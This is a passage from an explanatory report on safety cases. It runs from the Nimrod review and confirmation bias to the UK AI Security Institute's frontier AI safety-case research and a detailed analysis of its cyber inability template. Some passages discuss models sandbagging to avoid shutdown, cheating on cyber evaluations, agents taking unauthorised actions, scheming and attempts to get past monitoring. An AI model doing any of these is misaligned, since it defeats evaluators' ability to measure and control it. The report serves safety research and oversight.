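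Tim Kelly of the University of York, who had done much of the work on Goal Structuring Notation, published his own list of traps in 2008, a year before the review. One was the "apologetic safety case", which engineers write after finishing the design, when it is too late to change anything and they have to explain why each weakness is acceptable. Another was the oversized diagram, and Haddon-Cave reported seeing some that were yards long.

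Haddon-Cave blamed the way people had produced and checked this safety case rather than the method itself, and in 2017 he still described safety cases as "invaluable". The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* goes further than he did, claiming that his review cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident.

### From safety cases to risk cases

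Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations. He wanted an independent regulator for military aviation, personal responsibility for safety assigned to named individuals, and shorter safety cases that the armed forces would write themselves with help from crews and mechanics. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that writers would start from the dangers and not from the assumption that the aircraft was safe. He proposed defining a risk case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP".

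The government accepted 80 of the recommendations in December 2009. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), the new name, "risk case", was one of the four it rejected. Feakins and colleagues point out that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases rather than exist alongside them. The name has since been used elsewhere, for example at the old nuclear power station at Calder Hall.

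The ministry probably lost little by keeping the old name, since its guidance already accepts "not safe enough" as a conclusion. Haddon-Cave's definition also left out the structured argument and the body of evidence, which let a reviewer find mistakes. Two York researchers he consulted, John McDermid and Kelly, suggested a smaller change. They wanted authors to argue that the risks are under control, and to say where they are not, because no system is absolutely safe.

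Other reforms went further, and the new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), opened in April 2010. About two years later, the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* found that the people responsible for military aircraft understood the regulator's role and accepted its independence, although it had never been fully staffed. A senior commander now normally owns the safety case of an aircraft in service.

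Even so, the authority later found in its audits that many safety cases were still collections of evidence with no clear argument. In response, it has refused to publish a template that authors could fill in without thinking. Kelly had warned that organisations should worry when all their safety cases start to look the same.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a system safety expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes the more basic criticism that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. She argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and other papers that an engineer asked to show that an aircraft is safe will look for reasons to think it is. The regulator reads the argument in the order its author chose, and may end up thinking the same way. Leveson would rather have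 safety engineers try to show that a system is unsafe, because its designers are already trying to show that it is safe.

The Nimrod safety case fits her description closely. Haddon-Cave called such safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies", and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that the two critics have much in common. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that an author may be unable to avoid confirmation bias entirely.

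Some practitioners doubt that safety cases are any worse than the alternatives. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why the people who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer from the same bias. A contributor to another thread on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that presented the same arguments for the same equipment to civil certifiers and to safety-case assessors, and saw no systematic bias in either setting. But the contributor did see bias in an international software standard with weak requirements for accepting old software in a new use as "proven in use". That standard permits reasoning much like trusting the Nimrod because it had flown for 30 years.

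Experienced people made these observations, but nobody has tested them. They make it plausible that bias affects every kind of safety assessment, though perhaps not equally. Bias seems to be a greater risk when an author has to write a persuasive argument than when they have to complete a fixed list of tests.

One remedy that defenders of safety cases propose is to make the author search for defeaters, like the rust in the compressed-air tank, and record how each was resolved. This builds Leveson's hostile question into the safety case. But the author still chooses which defeaters to look for, and someone who is sure the aircraft is safe may stop after finding a few easy ones.

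The other remedy is outside review. Kelly warned that organisations train people to write safety cases but neglect the separate skill of critiquing them. Independence alone does not provide that skill, as the Nimrod had an independent adviser. A useful reviewer also needs time to read the reports, enough knowledge of the aircraft to go to the bay and look for the fire extinguisher, and the authority to refuse to sign.

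### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Nobody knows whether safety cases work. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) reviewed the research and called the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". Habli, Alexander and Hawkins all work at the University of York, where much of the method was developed, so they had no obvious reason to understate the evidence.

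The largest study that Habli and colleagues found, by Rinehart and colleagues in 2017, relied on earlier publications and on interviews with practitioners, who are likely to approve of a method they have spent years on. Other publications describe big projects that used safety cases and went well, but Habli and colleagues regard these accounts as little more than detailed anecdotes. They reject some of Leveson's criticisms, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of a project, but consider confirmation bias a credible concern.

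Accident statistics can't easily show whether safety cases work, because major accidents are rare. Suppose an offshore industry would normally have a major disaster once every 20 years, and that safety cases halve the rate. Over 30 years, the chance of having no disaster would be 47% with safety cases and 22% without them. A disaster-free 30 years would therefore be only about twice as likely if safety cases worked, so it would be weak evidence that they do.

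Safety cases also tend to arrive alongside other changes. After Piper Alpha, the government introduced safety cases and moved offshore safety to a different regulator, so any later improvement could have come from either. Comparisons between industries have the same weakness. Airliners have an excellent safety record without one overall safety case for each aircraft, but they also fly in much more predictable conditions than military aircraft.

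Habli and colleagues do not conclude from the lack of good evidence that safety cases fail. Most other safety methods lack good evidence too, and nobody can afford to build the same aircraft twice, with and without a safety case, to compare them. The researchers think it is more useful to ask whether the money spent on safety cases would do more good elsewhere, for example on stricter standards for a particular industry. They suggest watching engineers at work and testing rival explanations of what safety cases do, including unflattering ones. One possible explanation is that safety cases help mainly because writing them forces engineers to understand their own system. If so, automating the writing could remove much of the benefit.

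## Why did the UK AI Security Institute take up safety cases, and how has it worked with AI companies?

The British government set up AISI in November 2023, and within a few months the institute was testing frontier models before their release. In August 2024 it announced that it would also research safety cases, citing the limits of capability tests and the differences between AI companies. It did not claim that safety cases had prevented accidents in older industries.

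### The reasons AISI gave

The developer of a weak model can use test results alone to argue that it is safe. For example, a model that fails even simple hacking tasks is unlikely to help anyone hack into a power station. In 2024, AISI considered this kind of argument sufficient for certain severe risks, such as people irreversibly losing control of an AI system, because no existing model had the necessary abilities. But the same tests can't show that a stronger model is safe. Once a model passes the hacking tasks, its developer needs evidence for a different argument, such as that safeguards keep criminals from using it.

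In November 2024, AISI acknowledged that anyone who relies on capability evaluations as proof of safety is already implicitly making an inability argument. Writing the argument out allows a reviewer to challenge it.

AISI also pointed out that AI changes quickly and that developers approach safety differently, so it suggested that each developer build a safety case around its own technology and the setting in which people will use it. Cullen had taken a similar approach to oil platforms after detailed rules about equipment failed to prevent the Piper Alpha disaster. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already included something like a safety case in their plans for more capable models. AISI welcomed this but regarded safety cases as only one part of a developer's approach to safety.

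AISI expected a safety case for a powerful model to combine experiments, mathematical and conceptual arguments, failed attempts to break the safety measures, and information about the company itself. If a company published each of these separately, few readers could work out how they were supposed to fit together.

Flexibility also has a disadvantage when there is little established good practice to start from. British nuclear operators may choose their own methods, but they can usually draw on such practice. AI developers had much less of it in 2024.

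### The obstacles it expected

Every known way to measure or reduce the risks from very capable models depended on unanswered scientific or engineering questions. Anyone writing a safety case for such a model would have to assume the results of experiments nobody had done, or rely on methods that didn't exist yet.

AISI also expected much of the evidence to consist of failed searches for a problem. If a red team spends a month trying to get past a company's monitoring and fails, the reason could be good monitoring or a poor red team. Whoever writes the safety case therefore has to argue that the team had the skill and incentive to succeed, just as an engineer has to argue that a weak tank would usually fail the water test.

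Finally, experts disagreed strongly, both about how likely severe risks were and about which safety methods worked. AISI listed five disputed questions:

- Would a sufficiently capable model try to get around the measures that control it?
- Can people supervise a model that is better than they are at the task? Researchers hope that other AI models can help, but they can only test this approximately.
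- Can anyone prove mathematically that a frontier model is safe? Some researchers think nothing less will do, but most frontier developers were not using such proofs.
- Will models stop improving before they become dangerous?
- How much formal structure should a safety case for AI have?

AISI saw these disagreements as a reason to start early, because a published sketch gives critics something specific to challenge. The argument for waiting in case models stopped improving looks weaker now. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes "continued, rapid" progress that had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk.

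The question about control has also become more pressing. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. This makes it harder to assume that models will stay within their instructions, though it does not show that they will deliberately work against safety measures.

### A hub for research

AISI wanted to act as a hub. Its own researchers would write sketches and study how to structure them. It would also advise other groups, bring them together, and look for holes in their work. It began with these partners:

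- two frontier AI laboratories, which it did not name
- the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, on the types of evidence in a safety case
- Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, on evaluations based on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model
- Redwood Research, a non-profit organisation, on AI control and the threats it has to deal with
- another unnamed organisation, on automated AI safety.

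It planned to add others, including some working on "guaranteed safe" AI, an approach that relies on mathematical proof.

AISI wanted detailed sketches so that reviewers would know which evidence to ask for. From the claim that "interpretability makes the model safe", for example, a reviewer couldn't tell how the developer uses interpretability. The developer might use it only to detect misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The safety case would then need evidence that the detector is accurate, perhaps from a red team that had tried to fool it. Or the developer might use interpretability to remove the misalignment, and would then have to show that the removal worked.

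AISI intended to publish its sketches where possible. If a collaboration was too sensitive, it planned to have people with different kinds of expertise inspect the work, and to publish the suitable parts. This is a reasonable compromise with companies that have secrets to protect, but it makes the contribution of the two unnamed laboratories hard for outsiders to judge.

### Publications from November 2024 to June 2025

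AISI's list of safety-case research contains five publications:

- **12 December 2024:** *Safety case template for frontier AI*, on arguing that a model cannot raise cyber risk. AISI had announced it on 14 November.
- **28 January 2025:** *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, on preventing harm through the measures around a model.
- **10 February 2025:** *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety*, on how companies could use safety cases and what researchers still had to solve.
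- **6 May 2025:** *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, on having AI models argue against each other to help people supervise them.
- **5 June 2025:** *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, which AISI had presented in a blog post a week earlier.

AISI had planned to focus on loss of control and highly autonomous models. The control and debate sketches focus on these, but the cyber template and the safeguards example are about people misusing a model. Starting with misuse made sense because developers were already running tests that could supply evidence. The cyber template covers only part of a safety case. AISI noted that a full one might also have to show, for instance, that the relevant staff have the right knowledge and training.

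### Writer, red team and decision-maker

In February 2025, Benjamin Hilton, Marie Buhl, Tomek Korbak and Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, published the paper *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety*. They argue that safety cases can help show decision-makers that an AI system is safe. They also link safety cases to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies made in 2024.

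Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (2025), set out the process in a blog post about the paper:

1. A writer prepares the safety case and sends it to a red team.
2. The red team either rejects the case and gives the writer feedback, or approves it and sends it to a decision-maker.
3. The decision-maker either rejects it, again with feedback, or approves it and makes the decision.

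Both the red team and the decision-maker can reject a case, which is useful because they judge different things. The red team checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Even if it does, the decision-maker may find the risk described in the case unacceptable.

A second review also helps to catch mistakes, but only if the reviewers think for themselves. Suppose that the red team misses three serious flaws in ten, and that a decision-maker who read the case carefully would do the same. If their mistakes are independent, a flaw gets past both of them

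0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09,

or 9% of the time. If the decision-maker simply trusts the red team's approval, the figure is 30%. The Nimrod had an independent adviser who signed off the work without reading the reports, so the second signature added nothing. AISI's outline does not specify who should choose the red team, how much time it should have, or what happens if the company's managers want to overrule it.

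Buhl, Hilton and colleagues give three examples of how a company could use a safety case:

- **Before release.** The developer writes a case to check that a new system meets the commitments in its safety framework, and could send it to an outside red team.
- **During development.** Engineers are deciding whether to train a model to refuse requests about how to steal money from a bank. They consult a safety case that the company updates as it builds the model.
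- **After an incident.** Someone posts a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its restrictions, on social media. The response team checks whether the safety case from the model's launch already allowed for this, and decides whether the existing safeguards are still good enough.

The last two examples are closest to best practice in nuclear power, where staff are supposed to consult the safety case in their daily work. Both also require the company to keep its safety case up to date, because a response team that relied on an old one could reach the wrong conclusion faster than a team that had none.

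Buhl, Hilton and colleagues thought safety cases would at first be most useful for decisions inside companies. They could imagine companies later sharing them with third parties and publishing them in some form. Four months earlier, in a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Buhl and colleagues had also seen a role for safety cases in government regulation. Marie Buhl was the lead author of both papers, so the difference probably reflects what was possible at the time more than a disagreement.

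### Open problems and later research

AISI's researchers stated plainly in February 2025 that nobody yet knew how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier AI system. Some of the problems they listed concern the method:

- how to specify the top-level claim
- which notation works best
- how to quantify confidence in an argument
- how far arguments and evaluations apply beyond the system or setting they came from.

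The researchers also asked how much anyone could rely on capability evaluations, whether testers were drawing out a model's full abilities (elicitation), and whether future models might deliberately underperform (sandbagging).

ONR can compare a nuclear power station with a table of yearly accident frequencies. An AI developer had no equivalent table, so it would have to decide what "safe enough" meant before it could argue for the top-level claim in its safety case.

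AISI does not appear to have announced a new safety case since June 2025. Its blog index, *Updates on AISI's work*, runs to 26 October 2026, and no title or summary after May 2025 contains the term "safety case". This isn't conclusive, because researchers can publish papers without a blog post, and AISI has not announced on the blog that it has given up on the method.

AISI has kept working on the problems with evaluations. In July 2025 it published a protocol for elicitation experiments, and in December it reported on a trial of ten methods for detecting sandbagging. In 2026 it found that giving AI agents more computing power changed their measured capability, and that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Anyone who writes a safety case based on capability tests will need this research. But the index lists no comparable work on how to state the top-level claim,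 choose a notation or quantify confidence. AISI seems to have made more visible progress on the evidence than on the argument that should connect it to the top-level claim.

### Voluntary cooperation

AISI's later work with companies has mainly been testing and research. In September 2025 AISI described its continuing collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI to improve the security of their models. In December it signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind. A collaboration with Microsoft, announced in May 2026, covers evaluations of high-risk capabilities, tests of safeguards, and research on how society can withstand the effects of AI. AISI's short descriptions of these arrangements do not mention safety cases, though a company could use the results in its own safety case.

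All this cooperation is voluntary. AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. ONR, by contrast, can refuse a licence or shut down a reactor. AISI wrote in 2024 that the companies are "ultimately responsible for the safety of their models", so they resemble duty-holders, but no regulator can enforce the duty.

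In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Accounts differ on how much access AISI lost. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the US administration had blocked all testers outside the country. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* says British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, but it cites a letter in which AISI wrote that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

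On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Safety cases could make AISI a little less dependent on access to companies' models, because the company would gather the evidence and AISI could examine the written argument. But AISI could not repeat the tests without the model, and a company under pressure from its own government could withhold the safety case too.

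### The October 2026 post on best practice

On the same day, AISI published its post on technical best practice. The post followed the prime minister's commitment in September to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI wants to work with developers and others to establish good practices, which could later inform formal technical standards. It does not want to impose requirements on companies.

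AISI presents this as a project about practices and controls, and does not name safety cases among its aims. But it justifies the project partly by warning that risks now emerge earlier, while a company is still developing a model. A safety case written just before release would come too late for those risks. British nuclear operators avoid this problem by writing their first safety case at the design stage, and AISI's 2024 definition of a safety case covered training as well as deployment.

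Agreed practices could also make safety cases easier to write, as relevant good practice does for nuclear licensees. An AI developer could cite an accepted method for testing its safeguards and focus on what is unusual about its model. But it could also treat the practices as a checklist and never write the argument that its model is safe.

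## How does the argument that a model cannot raise cyber risk work?

AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI set out an argument that a model cannot raise cyber risk in their cyber template of late 2024. Goemans and colleagues chose an inability argument, which has to hold even without safeguards, because it is the simplest type. They chose cyberattacks because researchers understood fairly well how they cause harm. They regard the template as a proof of concept and accept that some of its claims could be false for a real model.

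The argument centers on uplift, the improvement in what a person can do with the model's help. The developer has to show that the model does not give attackers enough uplift to matter. The argument moves from a broad claim about risk to a test score that a reviewer can look up.

### The template in outline

In the codes, C stands for a claim, E for evidence and D for a defeater. A code ending in x marks a side-claim.

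- O: The system is safe enough to deploy, all risks considered (out of scope)
  - C1.1: Deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk
    - C2.1: It would not uplift attackers who use conventional methods, in any realistic setting, even without safeguards
      - C3.1: It cannot uplift a Technical Non-Expert in finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure
        - C4.1 and C4.2: It stays below the threshold on one set of tasks for finding weaknesses and another for exploiting them
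          - C6.1: It stays below the threshold in automated tests with human oversight
            - C7.1: It did not score higher than the Cybersecurity Apprentice baseline
              - E7.1: A second review of the result
            - C7.x: The testers drew out its full capability
              - C8.1: They made enough effort
                - E8.1: Records, guidelines and audits
                - E8.2: A watch on new techniques
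                - E8.3: Extra training of the model
                - D8.1: Attackers may keep their improvements secret
                - D8.2: Attackers may have better training data
              - C8.2: The model did not hide its ability
                - E8.3: Extra training of the model
                - D8.2: The training examples may not suit the model
                - D8.3: The model may resist the training
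              - C8.x: Nothing else could have held the score down (assumed)
          - C6.2 to C6.n: The same for other kinds of test
          - C6.x: These kinds of test are enough
            - E6.1: Expert input
        - C4.x: The tasks and thresholds are adequate
          - C5.1: The tasks are good stand-ins for real attacks
          - C5.2: The threshold is in the right place
            - E5.1: Experiments with people
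            - E5.2: Expert estimates
            - D5.1: Evaluators may pick tasks that the model fails
            - D5.2: Combined scores may hide real abilities
          - C5.x: Nothing else about the tasks matters (assumed)
      - C3.2 to C3.n: The same for other attackers, methods and targets
      - C3.x: The developer chose the right ones to examine
        - E3.1: Outside research or outside checking
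        - D3.1: Serious attack methods may be secret
    - C2.2: The system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks
      - E2.1: Monitoring
      - E2.2: A procedure for revising the safety case
      - E2.3: A procedure for taking the system offline
      - D2.1: Harm may come faster than the response
      - D2.2: The developer has reasons not to shut the system down
    - C2.x: Every attack is either conventional or novel (assumed)
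  - C1.2 to C1.N: The same for other dangers
  - C1.X: The list of dangers is adequate

The argument gives no evidence for the three claims marked as assumed, each of which asserts that a list is complete. Goemans and colleagues suspect that justifying such claims is the core difficulty for AI safety cases, because a frontier model is opaque and can do so many different things.

### A top claim without a number

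A full safety case would cover every serious danger from the model. Goemans and colleagues cover only cyberattacks, though they also mention chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and people losing control of the model. Somebody would still have to show that the list of dangers includes every major one and that several acceptable risks don't add up to an unacceptable one. They expect developers to rely on governments and other outsiders for this, or on standard hazard analyses from engineering.

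Goemans and colleagues don't define "unacceptable" risk with a number. Nobody can reliably convert a model's test score into a yearly chance of disaster, so a numerical limit would suggest more precision than the evidence supports. The right limit also depends on the model's benefits, and they leave that judgement to someone outside the safety case.

This is honest, but it moves the decision about how much risk to accept further down the argument. The only numerical threshold that a model can fail is the score of a Cybersecurity Apprentice on a set of practice tasks, so that score in effect becomes the limit of acceptable risk. The template does not explain why society should accept a model that brings an amateur almost to that level.

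The claim also depends on how the company releases the model. The company can't take back copies that people have downloaded, so Goemans and colleagues expect the safety case for a downloadable model to need more foresight.

### Known methods and unknown ones

The developer next divides cyberattacks into conventional attacks, which use techniques that defenders understand and currently observe, and novel attacks, which would use methods that AI makes possible and nobody knows yet. The developer can test a model on conventional attacks, but it can't write a test for an unknown method, so it has to rely on watching for novel attacks after release.

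Goemans and colleagues treat conventional and novel attacks as opposites and conclude that together they cover every attack, but their definitions leave a gap. A technique that researchers have described in a paper but no criminal has used is not conventional, because defenders don't currently observe it, and it is not novel, because it is already known. A developer could close the gap by defining a novel attack as any attack that is not conventional, but that would put more attacks in the group that the developer can't test.

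### Attackers, methods and targets

A conventional attack needs an attacker, a method and a target, a combination that Goemans and colleagues call a risk model. In their example, a Technical Non-Expert uses the AI system to find and exploit security weaknesses in critical national infrastructure such as the water supply. Other methods include writing malware and sending personalised emails that trick people into revealing secrets.

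They rank seven kinds of attacker and define six of them:

| Attacker | Skills | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Technical Novice | None, for example a disgruntled worker | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
| Technical Non-Expert | Some technical skill but little or no security knowledge, for example a data analyst | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
| Cybersecurity Apprentice | One to three years of security work, or an opportunistic criminal | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
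| Cybersecurity Practitioner | Three to ten years of security work | Up to $1,000 |
| Moderately Resourced Nation-State | Experts in every area; includes companies that sell hacking services | $1–10 million and several months |
| Well-Resourced Nation State | The same, with custom AI systems and private data | $10 million–$1 billion and years |

A Cybersecurity Expert ranks between the practitioner and the nation states.

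Combining just seven attackers, three methods and three kinds of target would give 63 risk models. A developer doesn't have to test them all, but Goemans and colleagues say it should test at least the "easiest" ones, which need the least sophisticated abilities. If the model can't help with those, it probably can't help with the harder ones.

The developer has to justify its choice, either by using risk research from a respected outside body or by having outsiders check its own research. Governments may keep the most serious attack methods secret, though, so the developer could miss one. Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities, which may know about such methods.

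The template defines uplift narrowly, as raising an attacker to the level of a higher tier. A data analyst who becomes twice as good at hacking but still falls short of an apprentice has received no uplift. An expert who can now attack 50 hospitals in the time it used to take to attack one has also received none. The most advanced nation states have no higher tier to reach, so by definition no model can uplift them. Goemans and colleagues recognise part of this problem and call for a measure that also covers larger and more frequent attacks.

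### Practice tasks in place of real attacks

Testing a model by letting it attack a waterworks would be unethical, so the developer uses proxy tasks, which are safe to run and should indicate how the model would do in a real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, which security professionals also use for training. The tester hides a random string of characters, the flag, in a practice system, and the model has to break in and find it. A computer can then mark the answer.

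The template has one set of tasks for finding vulnerabilities and another for exploiting them. In the easiest finding tasks, the model gets a short description of a known vulnerability and has to locate it in the code. Mid-level tasks involve vulnerabilities that existing software tools can find, and the hardest involve complex new ones that those tools miss. The exploitation tasks cover attacks on websites and operating systems. Developers can take some tasks from public collections such as Cybench.

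Using practice tasks in place of real attacks is like testing an air tank with water. The side-claim is that the tasks resemble real attacks closely enough for failure on them to be evidence that the model would fail at real attacks. Tasks could be good stand-ins because they involve the same steps as an attack on infrastructure, or because people who do well on them also tend to do well at real attacks. The developer can support this with experiments or expert opinion. It could also check whether someone who has seen the test results can predict how the model will perform in untested conditions.

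### Human baselines

The developer can't interpret a model's score of 20% without knowing how people do on the same tasks. Ideally, the developer recruits apprentices and gives them the tasks with internet search but no AI model. Their average score becomes the threshold. If this is impractical, security experts can estimate the score instead.

Goemans and colleagues warn that study volunteers don't have the motives or practical constraints of real attackers, which can distort the result in either direction. If bored apprentices solve fewer tasks than they could, the threshold will be too low and the developer may fail a harmless model. But if bored amateurs are testing how much the model helps them, they will make it look less useful than it is. A study could also recruit unusually good apprentices, which would raise the threshold and let a more capable model pass.

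The developer also has to choose how to run the tests:

- In a fully automated test, a model with some software around it works alone and a computer marks the result.
- In an automated test with human oversight, a person can give the model hints or adjust the software, which shows how little help it needs to succeed.
- In a human uplift study, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare their results.

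Uplift studies address the safety case's question most directly, but they are expensive and hard to run well. Automated tests cover the further risk that a technically skilled attacker could do better by building an agent, a program that lets the model plan and act by itself, than by chatting to the model. The developer should get expert input on which tests it needs, because a poor choice could leave a route to harm untested.

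### A worked example

The developer, model and scores in this example are invented. Apprentices solve 30% of a set of vulnerability-finding tasks, and the model solves 8 out of 40, or 20%. Claim C7.1, that the model did not score higher than the apprentices during the evaluation, is therefore true.

But the developer also wants to know how the model would do on similar tasks outside the set. Eight successes could be partly bad luck. A standard way to allow for this is the 95% Wilson interval,

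[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is the score, n the number of tasks and z is 1.96. For 8 out of 40, the interval runs from about 10% to 35%. The score is below the threshold, but the result is also compatible with a model that is as good as the apprentices. The developer can't yet claim that the model is less capable. With only 40 tasks, the model would have to solve six or fewer to bring the whole interval below 30%.

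So the developer writes 160 more tasks, and the model solves 40 of the total of 200. The score is still 20%, but the interval is now about 15% to 26%. The whole interval is below 30%, so the claim holds.

The extra tasks only help if they are substantially different from the old ones. Suppose the developer had made five near-identical versions of each of 40 tasks, and the model solved either all or none of each group. It would still solve 40 of the 200, but the developer would know no more than before, and the correct interval would again be 10% to 35%.

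The template has no side-claim about chance variation. The closest is the second review of the result, which should catch mistakes in interpretation. A developer could easily add a side-claim, for example that the upper end of the interval is below the threshold.

### What the interval leaves out

The threshold is uncertain too. Say the 30% came from 12 apprentices whose scores varied with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The standard error of their average is 15 ÷ √12, or about 4.3 points, and the standard error of the model's score is about 2.8. Combining them gives

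√(4.3² + 2.8²) ≈ 5.2 points.

The model scored 10 points lower than the apprentices, with a 95% interval for the gap of about zero to 20 points. The claim that looked safe with a fixed threshold is now borderline. Testing more apprentices would narrow the interval more than writing more tasks would.

The interval also doesn't reflect how the developer chose the tasks. Goemans and colleagues worry that evaluators could pick tasks the model does badly on, perhaps because the company wants to release it soon. Suppose the developer started with 250 tasks and the model solved 90 of them, or 36%. If someone drops 50 of the solved tasks as "unrealistic", the model has solved 40 of the remaining 200, or 20%. If apprentices still average 30%, the model now passes with the same comfortable interval as before, without anyone having falsified a result.

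An outsider could reduce this danger by choosing the tasks or checking them against an agreed standard. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, suggest that developers look for such bias in their own work. For instance, a developer might notice that it had picked an especially hard task and replace it with an easier one. They also give an example of circular reasoning, in which a developer designs a test on the assumption that AI systems lack the ability the test is meant to measure.

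An average score can also hide a dangerous strength. If the 40 solved tasks are all the website tasks in the set, the model is excellent at attacking websites, and a criminal could use it for that even though it fails at everything else. A model that is good at finding weaknesses but bad at exploiting them could also be useful to someone who already has tools for exploiting them.

The same applies to people and models working together. Suppose a Technical Non-Expert can solve 10% of the tasks alone and the model can solve a different 20%. Together they can solve 30%, the same as an apprentice, even without exchanging ideas. A developer that tests only the model would miss this combined ability.

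### Whether testers drew out the full capability

A low score shows that a model lacks a capability only if the testers got the best performance out of it. Goemans and colleagues describe two reasons they might not have. The testers may not have tried hard enough ("prosaic underelicitation"), or the model may have deliberately done badly (sandbagging).

How hard the testers should try depends on the attacker. They have to match what that person could reasonably be expected to do with the model. For a data analyst with $1,000, a few weeks of work on prompts and basic tools may be enough. For a nation state, they need the best methods available, including:

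- giving the model tools such as a web browser
- building software that lets it plan, act and correct its mistakes
- fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of successful attacks.

Testers should keep improving these on a separate set of practice tasks until the model stops failing for silly reasons and more work brings little gain.

Even the data analyst could do more than a quick test would suggest. Someone with several weeks can try the same thing over and over. If the model finds a certain weakness in one attempt out of ten, the chance of finding it at least once in 20 independent attempts is

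1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88,

or 88%. A tester who allows one attempt per task would record a failure nine times out of ten. Computing budgets raise the same problem. The attacker could spend most of the $1,000 on a single target, so a test that stops after $5 per task doesn't cover this attacker.

To show that enough effort went into the tests, the developer can keep a report and transcripts of them and have an independent reviewer read both. It can also show that it followed outside guidelines, such as those of METR, which evaluates AI models. An audit of the company's quality management would add some indirect evidence. Testers should also watch public rankings of AI agents to learn which new techniques work.

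Some attackers will know techniques that they don't publish. Nation states may also have better data for fine-tuning, such as a private collection of unreported vulnerabilities. Goemans and colleagues suggest more cautious thresholds to account for both. In the invented example, suppose that attackers with better methods could raise any score by half. They might then get a model that scores 20% in the test to reach the apprentices' 30%, so the developer would have to lower the threshold to 20%. The result of 40 out of 200 would no longer pass, since it equals the new threshold and the interval extends to 26%.

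A model might **sandbag**, or do badly on purpose, for example because it has worked out that a high score would lead the developer to shut it down. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered the models of the time very unlikely to be capable of this. As a safeguard, they proposed fine-tuning the model on correct solutions, which should bring out any hidden ability unless the model has become capable enough to resist the training. A steady trend from one model to the next would be some evidence against a sudden jump to that level of capability.

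Fine-tuning can also fail for ordinary reasons. The examples may teach a method the model can't follow, even though it could solve the task in a way the testers didn't think of. Or the model may learn the examples but be unable to apply them to new tasks. A low score after fine-tuning is stronger evidence that the model lacks a capability than a low score before it, but it is not proof.

Goemans and colleagues consider sandbagging, where a model hides its ability from testers, less relevant to a safety case that covers only misuse, and they expect a fuller case to address the model's own aims. But a misuse case depends on the same test scores, and a criminal might still find a way to draw out the hidden ability.

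The argument assumes that a score can be misleadingly low only if the testers made too little effort or the model hid its abilities (sandbagging). Too little effort here means failing to use methods that testers could reasonably have foreseen. If someone invents a much better method six months after the release, the score was too low even though the testers were not careless and the model hid nothing.

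### From easy attacks to hard ones

The whole argument about conventional attacks depends on the assumption that a model which fails at easy attacks will also fail at hard ones. This is usually true of people. Someone who can't find a known weakness with a hint is very unlikely to find a new one without help. The AI Security Institute's summary of the template, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, says only that the assumption is "very likely" to be true of AI systems.

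Tasks that are easy for people aren't necessarily easy for AI models. A model could fail at a simple task because it misreads a menu, yet spot a subtle error in a long piece of code. How much this matters depends on how often a dangerous model would fail the easy tests. Suppose 95% of harmless models fail them. If only 5% of dangerous models do, failure is 19 times as likely for a harmless model and is strong evidence of safety. If 25% of dangerous models do, the ratio drops to about 4.

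It is also unclear who would find an attack easy. The attack that requires the least human skill may be the hardest for the model. A Technical Non-Expert needs the model to do nearly everything, including deciding what to do next, while an expert may only need it to read a million lines of code and list the suspicious parts. A model could be good at that and still be unable to get a Technical Non-Expert through an attack.

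Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims ran into a similar problem. One premise was that the model would need to be as good at stealth as the most skilled humans. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives counterexamples. In July 2024, a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither incident involved stealth. Both were accidents, so they don't show what a hostile model would do, but they do show that severe harm doesn't always require the ability that the developer has tested for.

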